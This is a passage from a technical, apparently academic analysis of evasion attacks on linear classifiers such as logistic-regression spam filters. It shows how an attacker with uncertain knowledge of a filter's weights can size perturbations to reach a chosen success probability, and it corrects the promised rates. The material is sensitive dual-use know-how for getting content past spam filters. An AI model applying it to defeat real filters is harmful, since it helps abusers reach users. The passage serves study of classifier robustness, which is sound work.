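The attacker can use the normal formula, which needs only one fit, or produce a collection of weight vectors and use that as the prior. With a collection, the probability that an edit succeeds is the fraction of the vectors that mislabel the edited input.

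| Method | What the attacker does | What the resulting weights describe |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | draws examples from its own data with replacement and refits, many times | variation of a fitted w, centred near w_A |
| Many surrogates | trains on many fresh samples of the defender's size | variation of w_D itself |
| Posterior sampling | draws weights in proportion to their posterior probability, given its own data | belief about w₀ |

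Training many surrogates is the most direct method, since each one is a draw from the distribution of w_D, but it takes a lot of data. Sur and Candès could do it because they simulated their data, drawing 10,000 data sets of 4,000 examples each and refitting the model every time. An attacker would have to collect and label 40 million emails to do the same. Sur and Candès's simulation had one feature for every five examples, and the weights varied far more than the classical formula predicts, a failure that a later section discusses.

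The bootstrap needs only a single sample. Unlike the normal formula, it doesn't assume that the labels vary exactly as the logistic model predicts. It also works for a support vector machine, which has no likelihood from which to compute a Fisher information.

Posterior sampling needs an additional step because its draws are candidates for w₀. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) distinguishes the bootstrap, which produces draws of the estimator, from Bayesian resampling, which produces draws of the quantity being estimated. The attacker can get draws of the estimator by taking each posterior draw as the truth, simulating a training set of the defender's size from it, and refitting. The resulting weights reflect both V_A and V_D.

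The choice matters less in large samples. Exact Bayesian inference, the classic bootstrap and three related methods tend to agree as the data grow, according to *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026). They can differ visibly in smaller or less well-behaved samples. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Analysis of Linear Shock Compression Data* (2026), the bootstrap distribution for the slope of a fitted line was clearly wider than the posterior for copper, but the two were close for argon and nickel. In simulations reported in *poscosea* (2026), the posterior standard deviation was consistently smaller than the real spread of the estimates across data sets, and an approximate bootstrap came much closer. These are regression problems with no attacker, but a prior that is too narrow would make an attacker overconfident in the same way.

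Refitting has another advantage when the defender chooses the penalty from the data, for example by cross-validation. The attacker may then know the tuning procedure but not the resulting value of k, which also varies between training sets. The ridge formula treats k as fixed. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) and *Progression to the mean* (2026) both conclude that uncertainty estimates must include the variability that tuning adds. An attacker who reruns the tuning in every refit includes this variability.

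Computing time limits all of these methods. The normal formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per feature. For this reason, Gubri had to shrink his photographs of cats and dogs to 64 by 64 pixels, which still left 12,288 features. Refitting avoids the inversion but repeats the training hundreds or thousands of times.

### When the classifier itself averages over weights

So far the target has had one weight vector, which the attacker doesn't know. A Bayesian classifier instead averages its predictions over a posterior distribution on the weights. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks on Bayesian models, mainly for an attacker who knows the model, its prior and its posterior. The distribution over weights is part of the defender's model, and this attacker has no uncertainty about the target because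 the averaged prediction is a fixed, known function of the input. For Bayesian linear regression, the smallest ℓ₂ perturbation is given by the perfect-knowledge formula with the posterior mean in place of w.

Averaging the probabilities before labelling an email can give a different outcome from labelling it with each weight vector separately. Suppose three weight vectors are equally likely and give an altered email scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −4. The probabilities of spam are then 62%, 62% and 2%, which average to 42%. A Bayesian filter that blocks anything above 50% is certain to let the email through. But if the defender uses just one of the three weight vectors and the attacker doesn't know which, the email gets through with probability 1/3.

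Arce and colleagues also attack the predictive uncertainty of a Bayesian model. In a simulated linear regression, they tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction while keeping its mean. They expected little success with 1,000 observations, because that much data leaves little uncertainty about the weights, and altering an input can't change the remaining noise. With only 10 observations, most perturbations moved inputs away from the training data, where predictions are less certain. When they gave the two features a correlation of about 0.98, the attack raised the variance even with 1,000 observations, but it also shifted the mean.

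For an attacker who doesn't know the model, the paper's supplement proposes a weighted average over candidate models, similar to the first layer of Gubri's prior. This method averages the models' predictive distributions, which works for a Bayesian target but would give the wrong success probability in the three-vector example.

The paper's experiments with limited knowledge give mixed results. In the simulated regression, the attacker had fresh data from the true model and assumed a different prior from the defender's. Attacks on the predicted mean did about as well as with full knowledge at small budgets but significantly worse at budgets above 0.3, and attacks on the variance failed at every budget. Because the attacker's data and prior both differed from the defender's, the experiment can't separate their effects. Limited knowledge weakened the attack less against a small Bayesian neural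 network that rated wines. With a third of the training data and a budget of 0.5, the attacker got within 0.73 of a target value of 3, having started about 1.6 away, while an attacker with full knowledge reached the target almost exactly. But the attacker with limited knowledge held part of the defender's own data, which the threat model here rules out. In both experiments, the attacker computed the perturbation as if its own posterior were the defender's and made no allowance for the difference.

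## How far must an input be moved to succeed with a chosen probability?

An attack that just reaches the surrogate's boundary has about a 50% chance of fooling the target, because the target's boundary is as likely to lie beyond the altered input as short of it. In Gubri's method, the attacker therefore computes a perturbation that reaches the surrogate's boundary, then multiplies it by a factor λ, called the intensity, chosen so that the success probability under the prior equals the desired probability α.

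The first step fixes the direction, so only the distance remains to be found. The resulting alteration is usually longer than necessary. An α-adversarial example is the smallest alteration in any direction, so Gubri calls his own solution suboptimal. A later section covers the search for better directions.

### From a probability to a quadratic equation

As before, let w include the intercept and x an extra 1, and write s = w_A·x for the surrogate's score. Suppose the true label is positive and the surrogate gets it right, so s > 0. The first step is the ℓ₂ attack from the perfect-knowledge case, computed on the surrogate:

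δ₀ = −(s/‖w_A‖₂²) w_A.

This formula omits the intercept from w_A, and δ₀ has a zero in the intercept's position because the attacker can't change it. Any other attack on the surrogate could supply δ₀ instead, since the second step takes the direction as given.

In the second step, the target's score on the altered input is w_D·(x + λδ₀). Under the normal prior this score is normal too. Its mean is s(1 − λ), because δ₀ lowers the surrogate's score by exactly s. Its variance is

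σ²(λ) = (x + λδ₀)ᵀV_A(x + λδ₀) = q₀ + 2q₁λ + q₂λ²,

where q₀ = xᵀV_Ax, q₁ = xᵀV_Aδ₀ and q₂ = δ₀ᵀV_Aδ₀. The target mislabels the input when its score is zero or less, which has probability Φ((λ − 1)s/σ(λ)). Setting this equal to α gives

(λ − 1)s = z·σ(λ), with z = Φ⁻¹(α).

In other words, the expected score must lie z standard deviations below zero. The value of z is 0 for a 50% success probability, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. Squaring both sides removes the square root hidden in σ(λ) and leaves a quadratic equation:

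(s² − z²q₂)λ² − 2(s² + z²q₁)λ + (s² − z²q₀) = 0.

Squaring also loses the sign of z, so the equation is the same for α and 1 − α. If the coefficient of λ² is positive, one root lies above 1 and the other below. For α above 50%, the attacker needs the larger root, and the smaller one gives a success probability of 1 − α. Gubri substitutes both roots into the unsquared equation and keeps the one that satisfies it. An input with a negative true label leads to the same quadratic, with the signs in that check reversed.

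### A worked example

Take a surrogate with one feature, an estimated weight of 2 with variance 0.25, and an intercept of −1 with variance 0.04. The two estimates have no covariance. The input x = 1.5 is truly positive and scores s = 2, and the projection is δ₀ = −1, which moves x to 0.5. For α = 0.95, the quadratic is

3.324λ² − 5.971λ + 2.370 = 0,

with roots 1.20 and 0.59.

| λ | Altered x | Expected score | Standard deviation | Success probability |
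|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.78 | 0.5% |
| 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 1.20 | 0.30 | −0.41 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 1.27 | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.23 | 99% |

Moving the input 20% past the surrogate's boundary raises the success probability from 50% to 95%, and another 7% raises it to 99%. These extra distances are small partly because the standard deviation falls along the way. The uncertain weight multiplies x, so its error matters less as x approaches zero, then more again as x becomes more negative.

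For this reason, a larger λ isn't always better. The success probability can equal α at two values of λ, although Gubri describes the solution as unique. In the example with α = 99.999%, both roots, 1.43 and 8.88, satisfy the original condition. The success probability is above α between them and falls below it after 8.88, so the attacker should take 1.43. For some inputs and values of α, no λ works, as discussed in the later section on the highest attainable success rate.

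### Inputs that need no change

If the target already mislabels the unaltered input with probability above α, the smallest sufficient λ is zero. This usually happens when the surrogate also mislabels the input.

If the surrogate already misclassifies the input, the projection points back towards the correct side. When α is higher than the current success probability, the attacker has to move the opposite way, deeper into the wrong class, so λ is negative. The smallest perturbation that makes the surrogate wrong is strictly zero in this case, and multiplying it by λ still gives zero. Gubri avoids this problem by using the projection formula for every input, whether or not the surrogate labels it correctly.

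### Why one λ doesn't suit all inputs

Multiplying every perturbation by a fixed factor, say 1.2, instead of calculating λ for each input would not give every attack the same probability of success. In the one-feature example, an attack with a 95% success probability always ends at x = 0.30, but the λ needed to get there is 1.20 from x = 1.5, 3.05 from x = 0.6 and 1.04 from x = 5.5. It is largest from x = 0.6 because that input lies only 0.1 from the surrogate's boundary, so the safety margin is large compared with the original perturbation.

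If the attacker used 1.20 everywhere, the attack from 0.6 would succeed only about 55% of the time. Using 3.05 everywhere would make every attack succeed at least 95% of the time, but the input at 5.5 would move by 15.2 when 5.2 would be enough. With many features, the direction also matters, because the prior is wider in some directions than in others.

Gubri found that intensities varied widely in both of his data sets and concluded that using a single λ for every input is a poor strategy. The variation supports this, though he did not measure how much an attacker would reduce the perturbation by choosing λ separately for each input.

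### Three spam filters with the same accuracy

The first experiment used *Spambase* (1999), a public collection of 4,601 emails hosted by the University of California, Irvine. Of its 57 features, 48 are word frequencies, given as percentages of all the words in the email. Gubri fitted a logistic regression in three ways: without regularisation by iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), without regularisation by the liblinear solver, and with a ridge penalty by liblinear. He then computed the intensity that one spam email would need at α = 0.95.

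The first three columns below come from Gubri's results, and the last two are calculated from his figures. The surrogate's score on the altered email is the logarithm of the odds of spam. Dividing its absolute value by 1.645 gives the standard deviation of the target's score on the same email.

| Fitting method | Accuracy on unseen emails | λ for 95% | Surrogate's score after the attack | Standard deviation |
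|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRLS, no penalty | 92.61% | 12.06 | −174.5 | 106 |
| liblinear, no penalty | 92.75% | 1.33 | −4.6 | 2.8 |
| liblinear, ridge penalty | 92.75% | 1.28 | −3.9 | 2.4 |

The original email scored between 13.7 and 15.8 on all three surrogates, so the difference in λ comes almost entirely from the uncertainty. Gubri traces it mainly to coefficient 41, which is −48.08 under IRLS and −3.07 under unpenalised liblinear. Its estimated variance differs by 1,333 between the two fits, and no other entry of the covariance matrices differs by more than 12.56.

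In Gubri's notation the intercept is numbered 0, so coefficient 41 belongs to the 41st feature, which in UCI's list of variables is the frequency of the word "cs". Its weight is negative, so the word counts as evidence of legitimate mail and the projection adds it to the spam. The projection changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it relies most on the weight of "cs", which is also the weight the attacker knows least about.

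A rough calculation shows how this leads to a λ of 12, assuming that Gubri left the frequencies as percentages and that the email originally contained no "cs". Each unit of λ lowers the expected score by 15.8. If the added word causes nearly all the uncertainty, each unit also adds about 8.8 to the score's standard deviation. A 95% success probability requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 14.5 per unit, so the attacker gains only 1.3 per unit. Overcoming the original score of 15.8 therefore takes about 12 units. The altered email would be roughly 3% "cs".

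One possible reason this weight is so uncertain is that "cs" almost never occurs in the spam. Without a penalty, making the weight more negative would then keep improving the fit, so the final value would depend on when the solver stopped. The variance would also be large, because emails containing the word would have a predicted spam probability near zero and so carry little information about the weight.

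The data set's documentation isn't enough to confirm this. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999) gives "cs" an average frequency of 0.044%, a standard deviation of 0.36 and a maximum of 7.14%, but these figures cover spam and legitimate emails together. It also reports that the legitimate messages came from work and personal mail, which made the name "george" and the area code "650" signs of legitimate mail. The term "cs" could be a similar local marker, and counting it in the 1,813 spam emails alone would settle the question.

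The two unpenalised fits minimise the same loss, so a gap of 45 between their values for one weight suggests that at least one solver stopped well short of the minimum, or that no finite minimum exists. Either way, the large-sample covariance formula is doubtful for this weight, and so is the λ computed from it. The comparison still supports Gubri's conclusion that the attacker needs to know the fitting method.

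For the same email, the IRLS intensity was the highest of the three at every α above 0.5, and it began to rise steeply sooner than the other two as α approached 1. At α = 0.90, the median intensity across the test emails was slightly higher without the ridge penalty than with it.

### Does regularisation help the attacker?

Gubri also varied the strength of the ridge penalty on the spam data and plotted the median and outer deciles of the intensity λ. With a very weak penalty the intensities were unstable, which he counts as good for the defender. A very strong penalty helped the attacker, which he attributes to the smaller variance of the weights. When the penalty became strong enough to reduce accuracy, the intensities rose at first and then reached zero, the value for emails that the target is already likely enough to mislabel.

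With that exception, he concludes that regularisation that improves the estimates also helps the attacker. He hypothesises that the defender faces a trade-off between performance and security.

The ridge penalty can reduce λ because it shrinks the poorly determined directions more than the others, so the projection depends less on them. The smaller variance can't fully explain the reduction, because the condition (λ − 1)s = z·σ(λ) stays the same if every weight and every standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Along a single eigenvector of the information matrix, the penalty multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, h/(h + k).

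Suppose there are two features with information 100 and 1, true weights of 1 each, and no intercept. Assume also that the surrogate's weights equal their expected values and that the penalty leaves the information unchanged. For the input (3, 1) at α = 0.95:

| | No penalty | Penalty k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's weights | (1, 1) | (0.99, 0.50) |
| Variances | 0.01 and 1 | 0.0098 and 0.25 |
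| Length of δ₀ | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| λ | 3.34 | 1.15 |
| Length of the whole perturbation | 9.5 | 3.6 |

With the penalty, this attack needs a much shorter perturbation, which is consistent with Gubri's account. But the penalty also moves the surrogate's boundary further away, so the perturbation shrinks by less than λ does. His plot shows only λ, and the perturbation could be longer despite a lower λ if δ₀ grew enough. Testing the proposed trade-off would require comparing the full lengths λ‖δ₀‖.

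### Photographs of cats and dogs

The second experiment used 25,000 labelled photographs. Gubri normalised their brightness and added grey bars to make them square. Even at 64 by 64 pixels, the 12,288 features were too many for IRLS, so he fitted only a ridge-penalised logistic regression. He chose the penalty from 100 candidates by threefold cross-validation.

Accuracy was 73.37% on the training photographs and 58.07% on unseen ones, and he acknowledges that the model clearly overfits. The classifier mislabels 42% of new photographs before any attack, so it is weak evidence of how hard a good classifier would be to fool. He also had only about two photographs per feature, or fewer after setting aside a test set, so the large-sample formula for the weights is poorly justified.

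Gubri examined two photographs of cats closely. The surrogate labelled the first correctly, and λ rose with α as expected. It mislabelled the second, the photograph mentioned earlier, which needed no change for α = 0.75 and negative intensities for 0.90 and 0.95. People could not tell any of the altered versions from the originals by eye, according to the paper, and he had to magnify the perturbations a hundredfold to display them. Over the whole test set, the intensities seemed to spread out more as α rose from 0.75 to 0.95.

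Gubri shrank the photographs because computing the covariance matrix requires inverting a large matrix. But the quadratic depends only on q₀, q₁ and q₂, which an attacker could get by solving two linear systems, one for x and one for δ₀, with an iterative method that never forms the inverse. The number of features is therefore less of a computational barrier than he suggests, although having too few photographs per feature would still be a statistical problem.

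### Intensities without hit rates

Gubri does not check in either experiment whether the attacks succeed at the chosen rate. He reports the intensities, the accuracies and the surrogate's predictions for altered inputs, but he does not train independent target classifiers and count how many mislabel those inputs. The 95% is therefore a prediction from the prior, and a later section examines whether it is correct.

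A basic test would have been possible with the spam data. One could hold back some emails, split the rest at random into two halves, train the target on one half and the surrogate on the other, attack the held-back emails at α = 0.95, and repeat with new splits. If the method were accurate, about 95% of the attacks that needed a perturbation would succeed.

Gubri lists several other limits. The method covers only two classes, one type of penalty and a known specification. It also ignores restrictions on the features, so an attack on a spam filter could require a negative word frequency. For small samples, he suggests replacing the large-sample covariance with a finite-sample distribution, but he doesn't derive one.

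*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that attacks transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time. But those perturbations were tuned to fool the model they were computed on almost every time, rather than to achieve a chosen transfer rate, so the result can't confirm that an attacker who aims for a 95% success rate will get it.

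## Is the promised success rate the real one?

An attacker who uses Gubri's formula will usually succeed less often than the formula predicts. The formula uses the attacker's estimate w_A as the mean of the target's weights and the attacker's covariance V_A as their covariance. This leaves out the error in w_A and, when there are many features, overstates how far the perturbation lowers the target's score. The corrected success rates below are calculated, not measured.

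### The attacker's own error

Write w_A = w₀ + e_A and w_D = w₀ + e_D, where the two errors are independent and have covariances V_A and V_D. (If both parties use the same ridge penalty on equally large samples, w₀ stands for the shared mean of their weights.) Suppose the attacker has a flat prior on w₀, meaning that every value seems equally plausible before any data come in. Having computed w_A, the attacker should believe that w₀ follows N(w_A, V_A). The defender's error comes on top of that, so

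w_D ~ N(w_A, V_A + V_D).

The mean agrees with Gubri's, but the covariance is larger. Gubri chooses λ so that the expected score is z standard deviations below zero, but he computes the standard deviation from V_A alone. If the two samples are the same size, the real standard deviation is √2 times what the attacker assumes, and the success probability is Φ(z/√2) instead of Φ(z).

| Promised rate | Rate with the attacker's error included |
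|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 99% | 95% |

If the attacker has n_A examples, the defender has n_D, and there is no penalty, V_D is (n_A/n_D)·V_A and the success probability becomes Φ(z/√(1 + n_A/n_D)). An attacker who has four times the defender's data and promises 95% gets Φ(1.645/√5), about 77%. The extra data make the promise less accurate because V_A describes the attacker's estimate, which is now much more precise than the defender's. Rescaling V_A to the defender's sample size raises the rate to 93%. But for an attacker with a quarter of the defender's data, the same rescaling lowers the rate from 93% to 77%, because the formula still omits the attacker's own error, which is then the larger of the two.

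The correction replaces V_A with V_A·(1 + n_A/n_D) in the quadratic equation for λ. When the two samples are the same size, this amounts to aiming for a 99% success rate in order to get 95%. In the earlier one-feature example, the correction raises λ only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.27.

Adding V_A and V_D is correct only if the training sets don't overlap. If each party draws a random half of the same public collection, about half of the attacker's examples are also in the defender's set, and in large samples the errors in w_A and w_D have a correlation of one half. The covariance of w_D − w_A then falls from 2V_A to V_A, and the uncorrected 95% happens to be right. An experiment with overlapping training sets could therefore make Gubri's formula look better than it is. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (Bellec and Koriyama, 2024) studies such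 overlapping fits when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. For robust linear regression, it proves that the correlation lies between zero and the fraction of the collection that each fit uses.

### Following a noisy direction

The ℓ₂ attack moves the input along w_A, which includes the attacker's error e_A. Moving along the error lowers the surrogate's score, but on average it does nothing to the target's, because the defender's error is independent of the attacker's. For a step of length t against w_A, the surrogate's score falls by t‖w_A‖ and the target's by t(w_A·w_D)/‖w_A‖. The expected value of w_A·w_D is ‖w₀‖², while the expected value of ‖w_A‖² is ‖w₀‖² + tr V_A, where the trace, tr V_A, is the sum of the variances of all the weights. The fraction of the surrogate's drop that carries over to the target is therefore about

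r = ‖w₀‖² / (‖w₀‖² + tr V_A).

If the two terms are equal, the target's score falls by only half as much as the surrogate's. The trace is a sum over features, so the loss can be large even when each weight's error is small. The loss shrinks when the attacker has more data, but not when the defender does, because V_D isn't in the formula.

Consider an example with 100 independent standard normal features, true weights of 0.1 each, and no intercept. Each party estimates every weight with a variance of 0.01. Then ‖w₀‖² and tr V_A are both 1, so r = 1/2. The surrogate gives a fresh input a score of 2, and the attacker aims for a 95% success rate. Gubri's formula gives λ = 1.82, which lowers the surrogate's score by 3.64 to −1.64. The target's score falls by only about 1.82.

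Whether this drop is enough depends on the target's original score. If the true weights also give the input a score of 2, the target's expected score after the attack is 0.18, and the attack succeeds 43% of the time. But the surrogate's score on the original input is also partly noise. Among fresh inputs with a surrogate score of 2, the true score averages only 1. Across these inputs, the target's expected score after the attack is −0.82, and the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

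### Why a flat prior hides the loss

Under a flat prior, the expected value of w_D is w_A, so the attacker expects the target's score to fall by the full amount. The prior also implies that the true weight vector is longer than the estimate, with an expected squared length of ‖w_A‖² + tr V_A. In the example this is about 3, although the true squared length is 1 and the estimate's is 2. With 100 features, nearly all the points at a typical distance from w_A lie farther from the origin than w_A does, and under a flat prior they are as plausible as the few that lie closer.

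A prior centred on zero corrects this. Suppose each true weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², and its estimate has variance v. Given w_A, the expected true weights are w_A·τ²/(τ² + v). With τ² = v = 0.01, this halves every weight, as r = 1/2 requires. The remaining uncertainty about each true weight has variance 0.005, and the defender's error adds 0.01, so w_D ~ N(w_A/2, 0.015·I). In the example, the three choices of prior give:

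| What the attacker assumes about w_D | λ for a promised 95% | Average success rate on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|
| mean w_A, covariance V_A | 1.82 | 75% |
| mean w_A, covariance V_A + V_D | 2.17 | 83% |
| mean w_A/2, covariance 0.015·I | 3.08 | 95% |

The attacker doesn't know ‖w₀‖², but can estimate it as ‖w_A‖² − tr V_A, which makes r about 1 − tr V_A/‖w_A‖². With real data the variances differ between weights, so the prior shrinks the uncertain weights more than the others.

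A ridge penalty amounts to a normal prior centred on zero, but it doesn't necessarily do the same job, because it also shrinks the target's weights, which the attacker has to predict. In the formula for r, the shared mean of the ridge weights replaces w₀, and the ridge covariance replaces V_A. If the data determine every weight equally well, the penalty shrinks the mean and the error by the same factor, so r stays the same. The penalty helps when some weights are much less certain than others. In the earlier example with information of 100 and 1 about two weights, a penalty of k = 1 raises r from 66% to 83%.

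### Too many features for the classical formula

These corrections still take V_A from the classical formula, which assumes few features relative to the number of examples. Sur and Candès tested that assumption on data sets with 4,000 examples and 800 features, or five examples per feature. By common rules of thumb, five to ten are enough. The features were independent and Gaussian, and the variance of the true score, γ², was 5, so most labels were fairly predictable but not certain.

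The fitted weights were scattered around 1.499 times the true weights. In units where each feature has variance 1/n, the standard deviation of a fitted weight was about 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66. The standard errors that software computes from the fitted model were also too small. For a typical weight, they stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulated data sets.

In Sur and Candès's theory, each fitted weight is a·wⱼ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Both a and σ depend only on γ and on p/n, the number of features per example, and are found by solving three equations numerically. With ten examples per feature, a is still 1.168 and σ is 3.35. The inflation and the noise disappear only as p/n approaches zero.

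The inflated scale does an attacker little harm, since the target's weights are inflated too and a common factor doesn't move the boundary. The extra noise does matter. Zhao, Sur and Candès proved in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) that, for independent Gaussian features with equal variances, the noise points in a uniformly random direction at right angles to the true weights. With many features, the noise of two independent fits is therefore nearly perpendicular, and the fraction of the drop that carries over is

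r = a²γ² / (a²γ² + (p/n)σ²).

The table applies this to an attacker and a defender with samples of the same size. It lists the success rates on new inputs from the same source when the attacker uses Gubri's formula to aim for a 95% success rate.

| | 10 examples per feature | 5 examples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factor a | 1.168 | 1.499 |
| Real standard deviation of a weight | 3.35 | 4.74 |
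| Classical standard deviation | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Fraction of the drop that carries over | 86% | 71% |
| Success rate with the classical covariance | 79% | 69% |
| Success rate with the real covariance of w_A | 85% | 82% |

Even with the right covariance, the rate stays well below 95%, because the formula leaves out one party's error and assumes the full drop. To correct for everything, the attacker needs γ. Sur and Candès estimate it by drawing smaller and smaller subsamples until a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, then taking the γ at which the theory predicts separation for that subsample size. In one simulated data set, this gave a scale factor of 1.511, when the true value was 1.499. An attacker can do the same with its own examples.

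Zhao and colleagues extended the theory to correlated Gaussian features. The scale factor stays the same, but the noise in weight j becomes σ/τⱼ, where τⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j given all the other features. If the other features explain three quarters of a feature's variance, τⱼ is half the feature's standard deviation, and the weight is twice as noisy as it would be with independent features. In simulations with 4,000 examples and 800 correlated features, the theory's 95% confidence intervals contained the true weight 94.99% of the time, while classical tests at the 5% level gave false positives 10.73% of the time. The corrected tests also worked on simulated genetic data with 1,454 features that took only the values 0, 1 and 2.

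### When no finite estimate exists

With still more features, some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, and an unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (2018), Candès and Sur found the ratio of features to examples (p/n) above which this happens, for Gaussian features with any non-singular covariance. The threshold is 1/2 when the labels are random and balanced, and it falls as the labels become more predictable or the classes more unequal. When 90% of the labels belong to one class and the features carry no information, it is 0.255, or about four examples per feature. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, a finite solution always existed below 0.24 and never above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical feature distributions,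 a family that includes the Gaussian, and to other models with two outcomes.

Ridge fits exist on both sides of the threshold. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) showed that, for independent Gaussian features, ridge weights also behave like a scaled copy of the true weights plus normal noise. A stronger penalty lowers both the scale and the noise, and some intermediate strength minimises the average squared error. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes the ridge fit by the lengths of its components along the true direction and perpendicular to it. An attacker needs these two lengths to compute r, which is the square of the first divided by the sum of both squares.

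Less is known about ridge fits with correlated features. In *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression* (2023), Sterzinger and Kosmidis note that the results of Salehi and colleagues describe the weights in aggregate and don't provide inference. Their own theory allows any covariance, but for a different penalty, which pulls the labels towards 50–50 before fitting, so it helps an attacker only if the defender uses that penalty. They could only conjecture what happens with an intercept, which *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) addresses.

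Large-sample theory can also miss the effect of a penalty entirely. For linear regression, *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) shows that if the penalty is negligible relative to the sample size, the estimator's limiting distribution is the same as without a penalty. The formula then omits the trade-off between bias and variance, which still exists in any finite sample.

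### A model with 12,288 features

Gubri's classifier for cats and dogs had 12,288 features and at most 25,000 training photographs. If he set aside more than 424 photographs for testing, the ratio of features to training photographs (p/n) was above one half. For Gaussian features, an unpenalised fit has no finite solution above that threshold even if the labels are random, and any real difference between cats and dogs lowers the threshold. The corrections of Sur and Candès don't apply above the threshold, according to *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023).

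Gubri attributes the model's poor accuracy to data that are not linearly separable. If the theory applies to photographs, the training photographs were probably separable, and the ridge penalty or the solver stopping early kept the training accuracy at 73%. However, pixels aren't Gaussian, and the grey bars he added may make some pixels exact copies of others, which would reduce the effective number of features.

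The ridge formula still produces a covariance matrix here because the penalty makes the inverse exist. But its derivation assumes a large sample and can't be relied on with about two examples per feature, so the 95% success rate promised for these photographs has no sound basis. The available theory doesn't give a corrected figure. The model's overfitting also suggests that much of the fitted direction is noise.

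An attacker could measure the loss directly by splitting its own photographs into two halves, training a surrogate on each, and computing w₁·w₂/‖w₁‖². This estimates the fraction of the drop that carries over to an independent fit, without a covariance formula. The estimate will usually be too low for a surrogate trained on all the photographs, because each half is a smaller sample.

### Wrong assumptions about the source or the specification

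More data reduces all the errors above, but not the error that arises when the attacker's examples come from a different source than the defender's. If the attacker's source has true weights w₀ and the defender's has w₀ + d, the target's expected score on the altered input x′ shifts by d·x′, however large the samples are.

In the one-feature example, the attack with a promised success rate of 95% ends at an expected score of −0.41. With both parties' errors included, the score has a standard deviation of 0.35 and the attack succeeds 88% of the time. Suppose that positives make up 52% of the defender's examples but only 40% of the attacker's, while each class has the same distribution in both sources. In a logistic regression, this difference raises the defender's intercept by the logarithm of the odds ratio, about 0.5. The expected score becomes +0.09 and the success rate drops to about 40%.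 If both parties then collect sixteen times as much data, the attacker trusts its estimate more and stops at an expected score of −0.12, which the higher intercept raises to +0.38. The standard deviation is now 0.10, so the attack almost never succeeds, although the promised rate is still 95%.

A wrong specification can lower the success rate or make the attack needlessly large. Both happen in the two-feature example when the surrogate's weights equal their expected values. If the attacker assumes a penalty of k = 1 and the defender used none, the attack succeeds 91% of the time instead of the promised 95%. If the attacker assumes no penalty and the defender used k = 1, it succeeds about 99% of the time, but the perturbation has a length of 9.5 when 3.6 would have been enough. The fitting method can matter more than the penalty, as the weight of "cs" in Gubri's spam filters showed.

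Spreading the prior over several penalties or solvers, as Gubri's definition allows, protects only against the alternatives that the attacker thought to include.

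## What is the best perturbation under uncertainty, and what is the highest success rate it can reach?

Gubri searches along a single direction and leaves the exact problem of finding the smallest perturbation across all directions to future work. Under a normal prior, a short calculation solves this problem and also shows that no perturbation, however large, can reach some success rates. If the attacker instead has a list of possible classifiers, the exact problem can become intractable.

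### Success under a normal prior

Suppose the attacker's prior over the target's weights is normal with mean m and covariance Σ, which can be the corrected values from the previous section. To begin with, suppose also that the attacker knows how far the target's score has to fall, and call this required drop r. (It has nothing to do with the fraction r in the previous section.) A perturbation δ succeeds if w·δ ≤ −r. Under the prior, w·δ is normal with mean m·δ and variance δᵀΣδ, so the success probability is

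Φ((−m·δ − r) / √(δᵀΣδ)).

The numerator is the expected drop minus r, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the drop. A longer perturbation increases both.

Suppose the mean m has length 2, Σ is the identity matrix, and r = 1. All directions are equally uncertain, so the attacker's best perturbation points directly opposite m. A perturbation of length ε in that direction lowers the score by 2ε on average, with a standard deviation of ε, and succeeds with probability Φ(2 − 1/ε).

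| Budget ε | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 2.82 | 95% |
| 10 | 97.1% |
| unlimited | approaches 97.7% |

A 99% success rate would require 2 − 1/ε to equal 2.33, but it is always below 2. With probability 2.3%, the target's weights point so far away from m that moving against m raises the score, and a longer move raises it further. Success also increases more slowly near the ceiling. Increasing the budget from 0.5 to 1 adds 34 percentage points, while increasing it from 2 to 10 adds only 4, so an attacker who weighs success against perturbation size may settle for a lower rate.

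### The ceiling on success

The same limit exists for any m and any invertible Σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

−m·δ = −(Σ^(−1/2)m)·(Σ^(1/2)δ) ≤ √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) · √(δᵀΣδ).

Dividing by √(δᵀΣδ) shows that, for any positive r, the success probability stays below

Φ(√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)).

The attacker can get arbitrarily close to this ceiling with a long enough perturbation in the direction −Σ⁻¹m, so no lower ceiling would be correct.

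The quantity mᵀΣ⁻¹m measures how clearly the prior distinguishes the weights from zero. With m = w_A and Σ = V_A, it is the Wald statistic for testing whether all the weights of a fitted model are zero. A success rate of 95% requires a value above 2.71, and 99% requires a value above 5.41. In the earlier filter with the single feature "prize", the weight was 2.77, with a standard deviation of 0.22 including both parties' errors. The square root of the statistic is about 12, so the ceiling on the success rate has little practical effect there. It matters when the attacker has little data or the features are only weakly related to the label.

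### The best direction

To reach a success probability α, the perturbation must satisfy

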